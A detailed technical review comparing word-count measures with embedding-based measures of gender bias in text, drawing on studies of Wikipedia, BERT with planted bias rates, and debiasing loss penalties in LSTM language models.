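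Gender swapping makes the male and female counts equal by design, so it would bring this version of the score close to zero whatever else it changed. In the ten-instruction example, swapping takes the gap from 0.50 to 0, while filtering takes it to 1.00 because the only gendered instruction left is male. This may be why filtering doubled the score of the middle seeds. It removes stereotyped instructions of whichever gender has more of them, which can leave the rest unbalanced.

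If the authors instead took the difference for each instruction, a score near zero means that the classifier can hardly ever tell male from female. That would be a more meaningful result, since it would show that the gender can no longer be inferred from the occupation in an instruction. But it conflicts with their explanation of the paradox, because the classifier could easily tell two well-separated gender clusters apart and would give confident predictions and a score close to 1. Classification accuracy would settle which reading is right, since high accuracy would point to averaging first and accuracy near 50 percent to an inability to tell the genders apart. The authors promise accuracy figures alongside the bias score in the methods section, but the paper doesn't include any.

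In the plain runs, the classifier score is also highest for the low seeds (0.424), followed by the middle (0.140) and high seeds (0.057), while both other measures are lowest for the low seeds. If the classifier score captured the harm done by stereotyped text, starting from more stereotyped seeds should not reduce it. Class balance may explain the order. The low set's five gendered seeds can't divide evenly, and a split of four to one or three to two is very lopsided. The middle set's fifteen can divide eight to seven, and the 24 that the high set seems to contain would be exactly 12 of each. This explanation again relies on the reconstructed seed sets, but it gives the right order without reference to stereotypes.

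The size-matched version doesn't rule this out, because neutral instructions change the size of the set without balancing the genders. A better control would delete instructions of the more common gender until the numbers were equal, without swapping any. If the classifier score fell just as far, balancing alone would be enough to explain the drop.

### Filtering with the measure that gives the score

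The filter has a different weakness, because it relies on the count. For an instruction with one pronoun and one occupation, the count can only be 0 or 1, so a cutoff of 0.4 removes every stereotyped case. A count of the remaining text would be zero or close to it even if the filter had missed every stereotype expressed without a pronoun, so the count can't show that such a filter works.

Kattamuri and colleagues cite *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) as a source for filtering. That study measured toxic language mainly with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments. The researchers filtered their model's output with a separate classifier to avoid filtering and evaluating with the same tool. However, they filtered the training data with Perspective API because it matched the evaluation most closely.

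They also asked people to rate the results. On average, human ratings and automatic scores fell together, so the filters did reduce toxicity. But after strong filtering, the raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still scored as highly toxic. Welbl and colleagues conclude that the automatic score is then much less useful for guiding further improvement. Filtering also made the model less able to produce text about marginalized groups, even positive text. A gender filter could do similar harm if it removed ordinary sentences about female nurses along with the stereotypes, and the loss would look like progress in a count of stereotyped pairs.

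Kattamuri and colleagues publish no word counts for the filter, swapping or the size-matched version. This omission is the only reason they avoid scoring the filter with its own measure. The paradox is therefore a comparison of two scores that both come from sentence vectors, and the table for plain generation is the only direct evidence on how the count and the embedding measure relate. The most useful missing count is the one for the swapped text. A value near 0.5 would show that Gemma preserved the balance over three rounds, and a higher value would show that it slid back towards the stereotype.

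No later version resolves these questions. Kattamuri and colleagues wrote the paper for AAAI's *Shaping Responsible Synthetic Data in the Era of Foundation Models*, a January 2026 workshop that accepted papers of up to four pages and published no formal proceedings, which may explain some of the missing detail. The limitations they list are that they ran only three rounds, used only one model, and treated gender as binary. The workshop copy has the same tables as the version they posted on Preprints.org in November 2025, and neither links to code or to the generated instructions. With the instructions, anyone could recount the pairs, replace the unsigned margin with a signed one, and see how many male and female examples the classifier had.

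## The same Wikipedia text scored by co-occurrence and by vector similarity

Wikipedia allows a closer comparison than the Gemma experiment because researchers can count words and train embeddings on the same sentences. Two teams did this and published their code. Both teams compared their scores with the share of women in US occupations.

### Words that meet and words that share neighbours

Counting how often "nurse" appears near "she" measures first-order association. Cosine similarity can also reflect second-order association, in which two words occur near the same other words, whether or not they occur near each other. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2021) use these two words to explain the difference in *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*.

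Take a table with one row for each word and one column for each context word, and fill every cell with the PMI of the pair. Each row is then a vector. Suppose the table has only four columns, for "midwife", "matron", "surgeon" and "commanded", and these three rows:

nurse = (3, 2, 2, 0)
she = (2, 2, 0, 0)
he = (0, 0, 1, 2)

The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.86 and with "he" is 0.22, so "nurse" gets a female score of 0.64. The calculation doesn't use the number of times "nurse" appears near "she", which could be zero.

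Rekabsaz and colleagues object that some of these shared neighbours have little to do with gender. "Midwife" is gender-neutral by its dictionary definition, and "matron" combines being female with being in charge of medical arrangements. "She" occurs near "midwife" because most midwives are women, and "nurse" occurs near "midwife" because both jobs involve patients. The cosine combines these two facts into a female score for "nurse", although neither is about the gender of nurses.

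The two kinds of association can also differ in the other direction. "Husband" often follows "her", which gives it a first-order link to female words, but it appears in many of the same contexts as "man".

### How embeddings compress the counts

Rekabsaz and colleagues kept 197,549 words from Wikipedia, so their full table has 39 billion cells, and many related words never meet within the window. Skip-gram, one of the word2vec training methods, compresses such a table. It gives each word two vectors of 300 numbers: a word vector v for its role as the target and a context vector u for its role as a neighbour. The algorithm takes real pairs from the text, such as "nurse" and "ward", along with random pairs, and adjusts the vectors so that

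σ(v · u)

is high for real pairs and low for random ones. Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg showed that, under certain assumptions, this training makes v · u approximate the pair's PMI minus a constant. GloVe works more directly. It fits v · u, plus a correction term for each of the two words, to the logarithm of the number of times they meet.

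The vectors hold 119 million numbers, about one for every 330 cells, so they can't store every cell separately. Words with similar rows get similar vectors, and this fills gaps in the table. If "nurse" rarely appears near "herself" but similar words often do, the vectors will still associate "nurse" with "herself".

A researcher can therefore take two scores from one set of trained vectors. The dot product of the word vector for "nurse" and the context vector for "she" gives a smoothed, first-order estimate of how strongly the two words tend to occur together. The cosine between their two word vectors measures how similar their co-occurrence rows are.

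That cosine also covers more distant links. Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, built artificial sets of word pairs to test this. Some target words had the same neighbours. Others had entirely different neighbours, but those neighbours had the same neighbours in turn. The researchers measured distance as 1 minus the cosine:

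| Target words | Positive PMI | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Same neighbours | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Different neighbours that share neighbours | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| No overlap | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Positive PMI, which replaces negative values with zero, did not capture the indirect link, while skip-gram treated the words as identical. Real text is less tidy, but the result means that "nurse" could be close to "she" through a chain of several words. This is why Rekabsaz and colleagues changed their term for these measures from "second-order" in an earlier version of their study to "high-order" in the published one.

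### Which score follows the labour market more closely

Rekabsaz and colleagues trained their vectors on an August 2017 copy of English Wikipedia, with a window of five words and lists of 28 female and 28 male words. Their first-order score for an occupation w is

mean of σ(v_w · u_c) over female words c − mean of σ(v_w · u_c) over male words c

The second-order score replaces σ(v_w · u_c) with the cosine between two word vectors. The study correlated both scores with the percentage of women in the 40 WinoBias occupations and in 96 occupations from the census data of Garg and colleagues. Its other analyses used a longer list of 496 occupations.

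The main results are below. Rank correlation compares the order of the occupations, and linear correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

| Vectors | Association | 40 jobs, rank | 40 jobs, linear | 96 jobs, rank | 96 jobs, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | Second-order | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| PMI | First-order | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Positive PMI | Second-order | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
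| Positive PMI | First-order | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GloVe | Second-order | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GloVe | First-order | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Skip-gram | Second-order | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Skip-gram | First-order | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

First-order association has the higher correlation in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The two exceptions are GloVe's results on the 40 occupations. The preprint, *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018), nevertheless describes the first-order correlations as consistently higher in all three families of vectors. The published version, whose GloVe figures are nearly the same, notes the exceptions in its results but not in its abstract.

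Some of these differences are small relative to the uncertainty that comes from using only 40 occupations. A correlation of 0.61 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.77, and Rekabsaz and colleagues report no test of whether the gap between 0.57 and 0.61 could be due to chance. The 16 comparisons also reuse the same text and the same two lists, so they are far from independent.

The result changes when a plain count is compared with a standard embedding measure. First-order PMI, which is computed directly from counts, has correlations of 0.51 to 0.62, slightly below those of second-order skip-gram in every column. Positive PMI is slightly above second-order skip-gram in three columns and 0.01 below it in the fourth. The best row, first-order skip-gram, falls between the two types because it estimates direct co-occurrence with the smoothing of the embeddings. A good part of its lead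 over plain PMI must come from that smoothing.

The formula for an embedding measure can matter more than the order of association. Rekabsaz and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to shrink the PMI table. Average cosines computed from the resulting vectors correlated with the labour figures at 0.41 to 0.56, while projections of the same vectors on a gender direction, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, correlated at only 0.00 to 0.07.

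### Which neighbours produce the score

Rekabsaz and colleagues identified the neighbours that mattered most by rebuilding full-length vectors from skip-gram and multiplying them column by column, without summing the products. The largest contributions for "nurse" came from "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina", and those for "captain" came from "commanded", "capt", "quartermaster", "enlisted" and "Hugh". So much of the male score of "captain" reflects military subject matter. The published scores are based on cosines between the short vectors, so these lists are only a guide to what drives them.

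Whether such neighbours are errors depends on what the researcher wants to measure. They are irrelevant to how often Wikipedia presents nurses as women. But a reader's idea of nursing as women's work may come partly from its closeness to midwifery and housekeeping, which a count of pronouns leaves out. Rekabsaz and colleagues accept this point, giving the example that girls may be associated with pink through words for clothes. They recommend deciding what "bias" means before choosing a measure, and add that existing embedding measures may not be ideal even for the pink example, because they also bring in irrelevant neighbours.

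### Swapping the genders in Wikipedia

Rekabsaz and colleagues then tested how the two scores respond to gender swapping. They exchanged the gendered words in every sentence, added a random half of the new sentences to the original corpus, and retrained the vectors. They repeated this with all the new sentences. The average absolute change over the gender-neutral occupations was:

| Step | Second-order | First-order |
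|---|---|---|
| Adding half the swapped sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| Adding the other half | 0.012 | 0.016 |

For the ten occupations in the chart, both scores moved toward zero at each step and ended within the range the researchers treat as unbiased.

The drop is larger in the first step for arithmetical reasons. Suppose "nurse" is 3.73 times as likely near female words as near male ones, and the two kinds of context are equally common. Adding half the swapped text reduces the ratio to (3.73 + 0.5) / (1 + 1.865), or 1.48, and adding the rest reduces it to 1. The logarithm of the ratio falls from 1.32 to 0.39 and then to 0, so 70 percent of the fall comes in the first step. In the experiment, the first step accounted for 76 percent of the total second-order change and 73 percent of the first-order change.

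Both measures fell here after swapping, whereas Kattamuri and colleagues reported higher embedding scores. The results differ because of how the embeddings were scored. In the fully swapped Wikipedia, every sentence about "she" has a matching sentence about "he", so the two words have the same neighbours, and vectors trained on that text should place them at nearly the same distance from any occupation. The difference between their cosines is then roughly zero. Kattamuri and colleagues used a fixed encoder that had never seen the swapped text, and they took the absolute value of each gap before counting it.

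The claim that the first-order score is more sensitive is weaker. Rekabsaz and colleagues put both scores on a common scale using the highest and lowest associations in the vocabulary, but first-order scores are still more spread out. The average absolute score of a word is 0.047 for first-order and 0.036 for second-order. Relative to these averages, the two scores are about equally sensitive. The first step changes the first-order score by 0.94 times its average and the second-order score by 1.03 times its average, and the second step changes each by about a third of its average.

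The same problem of scale affects their conclusion that first-order association shows a more severe female bias in jobs such as nurse and housekeeper. Both scores place more occupations on the male side than the female side, partly because the list of "gender-neutral" occupations includes chairman, congressman and cameraman.

### A plain count that does as well

Valentini and colleagues compared embeddings with their PMI difference, which pools all the female words into one count and all the male words into another. On a 2014 copy of Wikipedia, the correlations with the share of women in each occupation were 0.71 for skip-gram, 0.71 for GloVe and 0.69 for PMI. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, the published version of the study, give 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 and add film and television subtitles as a second corpus.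 They also compare the scores with the share of women among people with 50 androgynous names, and with ratings of how feminine or masculine some 4,600 words seem:

| Text | Compared with | PMI | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Occupations | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | Names | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Word ratings | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Subtitles | Occupations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
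| Subtitles | Names | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Subtitles | Word ratings | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

No method leads throughout. The only large gap between PMI and skip-gram is for occupations in subtitles, and it rests on 44 occupations.

Pooling counts across a word list may help the co-occurrence measure by giving rare words little weight. In a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, "she" and "her" make up 86 percent of all uses of the eight female words from Caliskan and colleagues, and "hers" makes up less than 0.1 percent, so "hers" barely affects a pooled count. The embedding measure averages over the eight words, so "hers" has as much weight as "she".

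Two scores can correlate almost equally with the labour figures and still disagree with each other. If one correlates at 0.69 and the other at 0.70, the correlation between the two scores can be anything from −0.03 to 1. It is probably high, since both scores come from the same co-occurrences, but neither team reports it. The scores can also disagree on single words. In the subtitles, "evil" leans male by PMI and female by skip-gram.

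### Error bars, rare words and synonyms

PMI's main advantage is that its values convert into simple ratios, such as the 3.73 for "nurse". A difference of 0.1 between two cosines can't be converted this way, and Valentini and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether it comes from words occurring together or from a long chain of shared neighbours.

Counts also give a margin of error for each word. The full formula comes from the odds ratio, (a/c) / (b/d), where a and b are again the numbers of female and male contexts that contain the word, and c and d are the numbers that don't. The 95 percent interval for its logarithm is:

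log(odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when the word is rare in both kinds of context. In the earlier example of 30 female and 10 male mentions, the odds ratio is 6.15 and the ratio of probabilities is 6. The last two terms under the root are tiny, so in practice the interval depends on a and b.

Embedding studies usually test significance by shuffling words between the female and male lists, which can't work with only one word per list. When Valentini and colleagues did this for skip-gram on Wikipedia, only two occupations had scores significantly different from zero, compared with most occupations under the odds-ratio test. Shuffling tests how much the score depends on the choice of gendered words, whereas the odds-ratio test estimates how much it might vary by chance in another sample of similar text.

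The odds-ratio interval is probably too narrow because it is calculated as if every co-occurrence were independent. A single mention of "nurse" can fall near "she", "her" and "woman" at once, and one biography can contain dozens of mentions.

Word counts are less reliable for rare words. Valentini and colleagues found a significant bias for "nurture" in Wikipedia but not for its rarer synonym "nourish". The count alone can't show whether "nourish" is neutral or merely too rare, so they advise including all the relevant synonyms and word forms. Zero counts also require adding a small constant to each cell, and the choice of constant can strongly affect the result. If a word appears four times with female words and never with male words, and the two groups have equal numbers of contexts, adding 0.5, as they did in this study, gives a ratio of 9. Adding 0.01, the value in their study of word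 frequency, gives 401.

Embeddings can place "nourish" near "nurture" because the two words appear in similar contexts. Schlechtweg and colleagues found indirect support for this advantage. They trained PMI vectors on a small corpus of about ten million words and added artificial pairs linking words to their neighbours' neighbours. For fairly rare words, the extra pairs brought the similarity scores closer to human judgements. The pairs did not improve skip-gram's scores, as would be expected if skip-gram already contained this information.

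Direct counts also contain errors. *Sexist textbooks*, which applied both methods to 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which counts as a male doctor although the sentence doesn't mention the doctor's gender.

### Scores that change with word frequency

Embeddings also reflect how common a word is. "He" appears 11.8 million times in the 2021 Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak suggest that this imbalance produces the male-leaning scores of frequent words, which persisted after they shuffled the whole text.

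Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested the idea directly in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word appeared a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" still appeared more than three million times. Then they retrained the embeddings and scored 4,384 words by their cosine similarity with "she" minus their cosine similarity with "he". Random deletion leaves the mix of words around "he" the same on average, so a PMI difference would become noisier but should not shift much.

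The embedding scores did shift. With GloVe, frequent words moved toward whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words moved toward the other. Once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". With FastText, a related method, every word scored as female. With skip-gram, only the scores for frequent words changed. The underlying link between similarity and frequency appeared in all 78 combinations of training settings that the researchers tried on shuffled text. The distortion of bias scores also affected comparisons of "African" with "European" and "rich" with "poor".

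They suggest choosing female and male words of similar frequency, or duplicating documents until the two groups balance. Gender swapping also balances the groups, because it makes "he" and "she" equally common. Part of the fall in the second-order score on swapped Wikipedia may therefore come from removing a frequency error rather than a stereotype.

The distortion matters most in comparisons between texts, including texts from different periods. If one corpus mentions women more often than another, their embedding scores can differ even when both describe nurses and engineers in the same way.

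### Labour statistics as a yardstick

Rekabsaz and colleagues rank their measures by how well they match the labour market. This assumes, as their preprint states, that gender bias in text reflects gender bias in the world. The assumption is reasonable for a rough check, since a score that rated carpentry as a female job would be hard to trust, but it is much less suited to choosing between measures with correlations of 0.65 and 0.70.

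Wikipedia mostly describes well-known people, from many countries and centuries, so even an exact measurement of how it treats lawyers or chefs may not match the US workforce of 2015. Correlation also ignores the size of the bias, so doubling every association in a text would not change its correlation with the labour figures. The result depends on the choice of occupations too. Second-order GloVe has a rank correlation of 0.60 on one list and 0.39 on the other, a larger gap than any between first-order and second-order association for GloVe or skip-gram.

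One might even expect a measure of stereotypes to differ from employment figures. Garg and colleagues also removed the part of the embedding scores and of people's ratings that employment explained, and found that the remainders correlated at 0.65. At least some of the mismatch between embeddings and the labour market therefore reflects stereotypes rather than noise. A first-order score that matches employment more closely may record who does which job more accurately without measuring stereotyping any better.

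Embedding scores can also closely match another measure of bias for the wrong reason. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) applied the Word Embedding Association Test to social media posts from different US metropolitan areas. The scores correlated strongly with several measures of racial animus, but only via name frequency. Without a check on frequency, the correlation would have looked like proof that the test measured hostile language.

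In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) test bias measures in several ways, including against employment trends. They report that some earlier embedding measures correlate with those trends negatively or not at all. They define bias as the distance between the associations in a text and a reference that the researcher must state. The reference could be equal association with each group, the make-up of the workforce, or a model's training data.

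The choice of reference distribution can reverse the direction of a word's measured bias. If "nurse" is 3.73 times as likely near female words as near male words, its association is 79 percent female and 21 percent male. Measured against equal shares, it has a female bias of 0.58, the sum of the two 0.29 gaps from one half. Measured against a workforce in which 90 percent of nurses are women, it has a male bias of 0.22. A researcher who uses the workforce as the reference can't also count an exact match with it as evidence of bias.

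Shuffled Wikipedia text is a stricter test because every measure should give zero on average. For frequent words, PMI came much closer to zero than skip-gram or GloVe did.

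## Models whose bias was planted or penalised on purpose

Nobody knows the true amount of gender bias in Wikipedia, so a high correlation with employment figures can't prove that a measure is right. Some researchers have instead built a known bias into a model, or reduced one during training, and then checked which scores changed. Their models are small and now outdated. They are either early transformers such as BERT or LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and came before the transformers behind today's chatbots. Retraining these models takes little enough computation to allow hundreds of controlled comparisons.

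### Teaching BERT how often a nurse is "he"

BERT learns by filling in hidden words. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) used this to plant a bias of known size. They wrote 30 template sentences, like "the nurse enjoyed her lunch", and put 258 occupations into each. They randomly chose what share of each occupation's pronouns would be male, such as 60 percent for "nurse". During training they hid only the pronouns, so BERT had to learn which gender went with which job.

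The male rates for occupations did not follow real stereotypes. A model could be trained on mostly male nurses and female carpenters, so a score that reflected only BERT's earlier associations would do badly. The average male rate ranged from 25 to 75 percent, and the standard deviation across occupations from 0.10 to 0.35. There were five models for each of the 66 combinations of average and standard deviation, or 330 in all.

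To check that BERT had learned the rates, the researchers had each model fill in pronouns in 20 new templates. They accepted a model only if its probabilities for the male pronoun matched the planted rates with an R² above 0.7. R², the square of the correlation, is the share of variation that a straight-line relation accounts for.

The planted rate is a lexical count without the usual errors, since each sentence pairs one occupation with a pronoun for the same person. The experiment therefore measures how much of a known count a cosine score can recover:

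| Score for one occupation | What it computes | Average R² with planted rate |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT association, SAME | Similarity to male words minus similarity to female words | about 0.4 |
| Direct Bias | Absolute cosine with a gender direction | about 0.1 |
| MAC | Average cosine distance from all gendered words | about 0 |
| BERT's own pronoun probabilities | Chance of a male pronoun in new sentences | above 0.7, by selection |

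WEAT is the association test of Caliskan and colleagues. SAME, a score from Schröder and colleagues, divides the WEAT association by the distance between the average male and average female vectors. That distance is constant within a model, so the two scores have the same correlation there. The division matters when comparing models, because a model that places male and female words far apart can produce larger WEAT associations.

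The best cosine scores left about 60 percent of the variation between occupations unexplained, even though the models' pronoun predictions closely followed the planted rates. The results varied widely between models. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some models store the association in a non-linear way, which would affect their predictions without showing up in the angles between vectors.

### Why scores without a direction missed the planted rates

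MAC fails because it never compares the genders. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "nurse" has a cosine of 0.936 with "she" and 0.600 with "he", which gives an average distance of 0.232. A word that leans equally far towards "he" gets the same score, and a neutral word gets 0.200. The score mostly reflects how close a word is to gendered words in general.

Direct Bias compares the genders but discards the sign. Schröder and colleagues allowed for this by plotting it against the distance of the planted rate from one half, and it still did badly. One likely reason is that an unsigned score depends on an accurate zero point. For example, five occupations with male rates of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent might get scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which are all 0.4 too high but have a correlation of 1 with the rates. The distances of the rates from one half are 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4,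 and the unsigned scores have a correlation of 0 with those distances.

The zero point seems unreliable in these models. Schröder and colleagues also tested whether any cosine score was related to how male a model's pronoun predictions were on average. Only their signed average was significantly related, with an R² of 0.21.

They attribute the weakness of Direct Bias to how it chooses the gender direction. Direct Bias uses the direction that explains most of the variation among the differences between paired words, while SAME uses the average difference. Suppose two female words are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male counterparts are at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The male word is 2 higher on the first axis in both pairs, but on the second axis it is 4 lower in one pair and 4 higher in the other. The average difference therefore lies along the first axis, and the direction of greatest variation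 lies along the second. Direct Bias would then give the maximum score to an occupation at (0, 1), which is equally similar to both genders, and zero to one at (1, 0), which leans strongly male.

In *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), Schröder and colleagues found something similar in a real model, BERT. The direction they computed from 25 word pairs mostly reflected two unusual pairs, and a direction computed without those two represented the other 23 much better. In the planted-bias experiment, the directions found by the two methods differed by an average of 10.9 degrees in models where Direct Bias did nearly as well as SAME, and by 17.6 degrees where it did much worse.

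*So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, supports this explanation. The group planted new rates for 100 occupations with 165 templates, and this time measured the planted bias as an unsigned distance from an equal split. A sentence version of WEAT and BERT's own pronoun probabilities each had a correlation of 0.64 with the planted bias, while Direct Bias had a correlation of 0.35. The squared correlations, 0.41 and 0.12, are almost the same as in the earlier experiment, so losing the sign can't be the whole problem.

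In the follow-up, the sentence version of WEAT often changed sign between models trained on the same planted rates, so a single model's score could indicate the wrong direction of bias. Direct Bias correlated only 0.17 with planted ethnic bias and −0.10 with planted religious bias, although BERT's pronoun-style predictions for those groups matched the planted rates fairly well.

WEAT's effect size, which many debiasing studies report, can also fall when stereotyping increases. If two male jobs each have an association of 0.1 and two female jobs each have −0.1, the effect size is 2, its maximum. If one male job rises to 0.9 and one female job falls to −0.9, the effect size drops to 1.56, because the spread of the associations grows faster than the gap between the group averages. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, Schröder and colleagues found that a list of jobs with clearly separate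 male and female groups had a lower effect size than a list whose groups were barely separated.

### Penalising gender in the word vectors

Bordia and Bowman tried to lower a count by changing the vectors. They trained LSTMs on three collections of text: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and a sample of CNN/Daily Mail news. Training adjusts a model to minimise a number called the loss, which normally measures its errors in predicting the next word. They added a penalty to it:

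penalty = λ ‖N B‖²

N holds the embeddings of words that should be neutral. B holds the gender subspace, the few directions that explain half the variation in the differences between paired words such as "man" and "woman". The squared term sums the squared projections of the neutral words onto those directions, and λ sets its weight relative to prediction.

Each trained model then wrote about a million words. For every word, Bordia and Bowman calculated the log ratio of its rates near female and male words, both in this output and in the training text, and fitted a line:

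score in generated text = β × score in training text + c

A slope β of 1 would mean that the model reproduces the associations at full strength, and 0 that it reproduces none of them. With a window of ten words on either side, the slopes were:

| λ | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.27 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.20 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
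| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

A light penalty lowered the slope in all three collections, but increasing the penalty did not keep lowering it. On Penn Treebank, the slope fell from 0.40 to 0.31 and then rose to 0.45 as the penalty increased.

On Penn Treebank, the average absolute bias of the model's words rose from 0.74 without the penalty to 0.84 at λ = 1.0. Bordia and Bowman think a heavy penalty makes the model unstable, but their perplexity results offer little support for this. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 62.56 without the penalty and 62.63 at λ = 1.0, so the model predicted text about equally well.

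The location of the penalty explains more, because in the reported runs it applied only to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the model. The layers above them, and the output embeddings that help to determine the next word, could still learn gender associations. If "she" often follows "nurse" in the training text, predicting "she" there still lowers the model's prediction error. Bordia and Bowman acknowledge this gap in their method.

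This explains why the effect is limited, but not why the slope rises again. The rise may be partly noise, since the slopes are reported without margins of error, and those for WikiText-2 go up and down without a clear trend.

The choice of counting rule could also change the conclusion. For the same million words, the Penn Treebank slope at λ = 1.0 was −0.30 with the no-cutoff window and 0.38 with the ten-word window. The negative slope implies that the model reversed the associations in its training text, while the positive slope implies that it reproduced them about as strongly as the model without a penalty, whose slope was 0.40.

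The published word lists also put "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones, apparently by mistake. This doesn't affect the gender subspace, because subtracting two vectors in either order gives a difference along the same line. It would distort the counts if Bordia and Bowman used the same lists for them.

### Penalising unequal output

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, put the penalty at the other end of the model. At every position in the text, their LSTM gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. They took 223 pairs such as "actor" and "actress" and added this to the loss:

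penalty = λ × average over pairs of |log( p(female word) / p(male word) )|

The loss term is zero when both words in every pair are equally likely. The study compared it with Bordia and Bowman's embedding penalty and with gender swapping, using the same sample of about 8 million words from the Daily Mail for all of them. Each model then generated 10,000 documents of 500 words.

They scored this text with two lexical counts, and the model's vectors with an embedding measure:

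raw count = average of |log( c(w, male) / c(w, female) )|

conditional count = average of |log( P(w | male) / P(w | female) )|

embedding score = sum of | distance(o, male word) − distance(o, female word) |

Here c(w, male) is the number of times the neutral word w occurs near male words, and o is an occupation. The embedding score uses straight-line distances instead of cosines. None of the three scores shows which gender a word leans towards.

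Two columns of the results table seem to have each other's headings. The column labelled as the effect of a gendered word on the probability of an occupation has a value of 97.762 for the ordinary model. By the paper's formula this would be an average log ratio, so the probabilities would typically differ by a factor of more than 10⁴², which is not credible. Qian and colleagues also write that their penalty lowered embedding bias by 98.98 percent at λ = 1. That is the fall in this column, whereas the column labelled as embedding bias falls by 99.6 percent. The table below gives the changes from the ordinary model under both readings:

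| Method | Raw count | Conditional count | Embedding score, as labelled | Embedding score, if swapped | Male words per female word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.531 | 0.282 | 0.528 | 97.762 | 1.42 |
| Output penalty, λ = 0.01 | −7% | −13% | −85% | −90% | 1.45 |
| Output penalty, λ = 0.1 | −14% | −26% | −97% | −98% | 1.46 |
| Output penalty, λ = 1 | −59% | −46% | −99.6% | −99.0% | 1.05 |
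| Embedding penalty | −28% | +17% | −29% | +11% | 1.03 |
| Gender swapping | −61% | −47% | −49% | −42% | 1.04 |

The choice of interpretation makes little difference for the output penalty and gender swapping, but it changes the conclusion about whether the embedding penalty made the vectors less biased or more biased.

With the output penalty at λ = 0.01, the embedding score almost disappeared but the raw count barely changed. This is probably partly because the penalty weights all 223 word pairs equally. "He" and "she" get the same weight as "congressman" and "congresswoman", although they account for a large part of the gendered words in ordinary text. The average over pairs can therefore become tiny while "he" remains much more likely than "she". The generated text still had 1.45 male words for each female word, so the raw count would have been about 0.37, the logarithm of that ratio,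 even if every neutral word had occurred at equal rates near male and female words.

The vectors probably changed so much because the penalty made those of paired gendered words more alike. The easiest way to make "actor" and "actress" equally likely everywhere is to give them nearly the same output vector. Many LSTMs use the same vectors for input and output. Qian and colleagues don't state whether theirs did, but its layer sizes would allow it. If it did, the two words would be at nearly the same distance from every occupation. An embedding score of zero would then mean that the gendered words had nearly the same vectors, regardless of what the model had learned about occupations such as nursing.

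The penalty applies even where the context already makes clear whether a person is male or female, which is a drawback when gender matters. Qian and colleagues propose a version that takes context into account as future work.

**Embedding penalty.** The two counts moved in opposite directions here because only the raw count includes the surplus of male words, which adds the logarithm of the male-to-female ratio to every word's score. As male and female words became about equally common, that term fell from 0.35 to 0.03, lowering the raw count even though the associations of individual words had grown stronger. Another of their tests also found more bias: after prompts such as "The doctor is a", the average gap between the probabilities of male and female words rose by 29 percent. If the embedding column is labelled correctly, the vectors became less biased while the output became more biased.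 If the labels are swapped, the penalty did not reduce bias even in the vectors, as measured by distance. In either case, penalising the input vectors did not make the model's word choices more equal.

**Gender swapping.** Swapping changes the training text, so it should affect the counts most directly. The augmented text has no imbalance for the listed pairs, but the conditional count for the generated text was still 0.149. This may be close to the lowest value the measure can reach, because random errors don't cancel in an average of absolute values. A neutral word that occurs about 57 times near each gender would score 0.15 on average by chance alone. The stronger output penalties also levelled off between 0.15 and 0.16.

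Qian and colleagues' vectors kept about half of their bias. Unlike Rekabsaz and colleagues, who trained new vectors on swapped Wikipedia, they started from GloVe vectors that already contained associations from other text. Training on the swapped articles may have overwritten only some of these associations. Swapping also can't help with words that have no counterpart, such as "pregnant". Combining the swapped data with the output penalty at λ = 0.5 brought the embedding score to zero and the raw count to 0.205, the lowest in the experiment.

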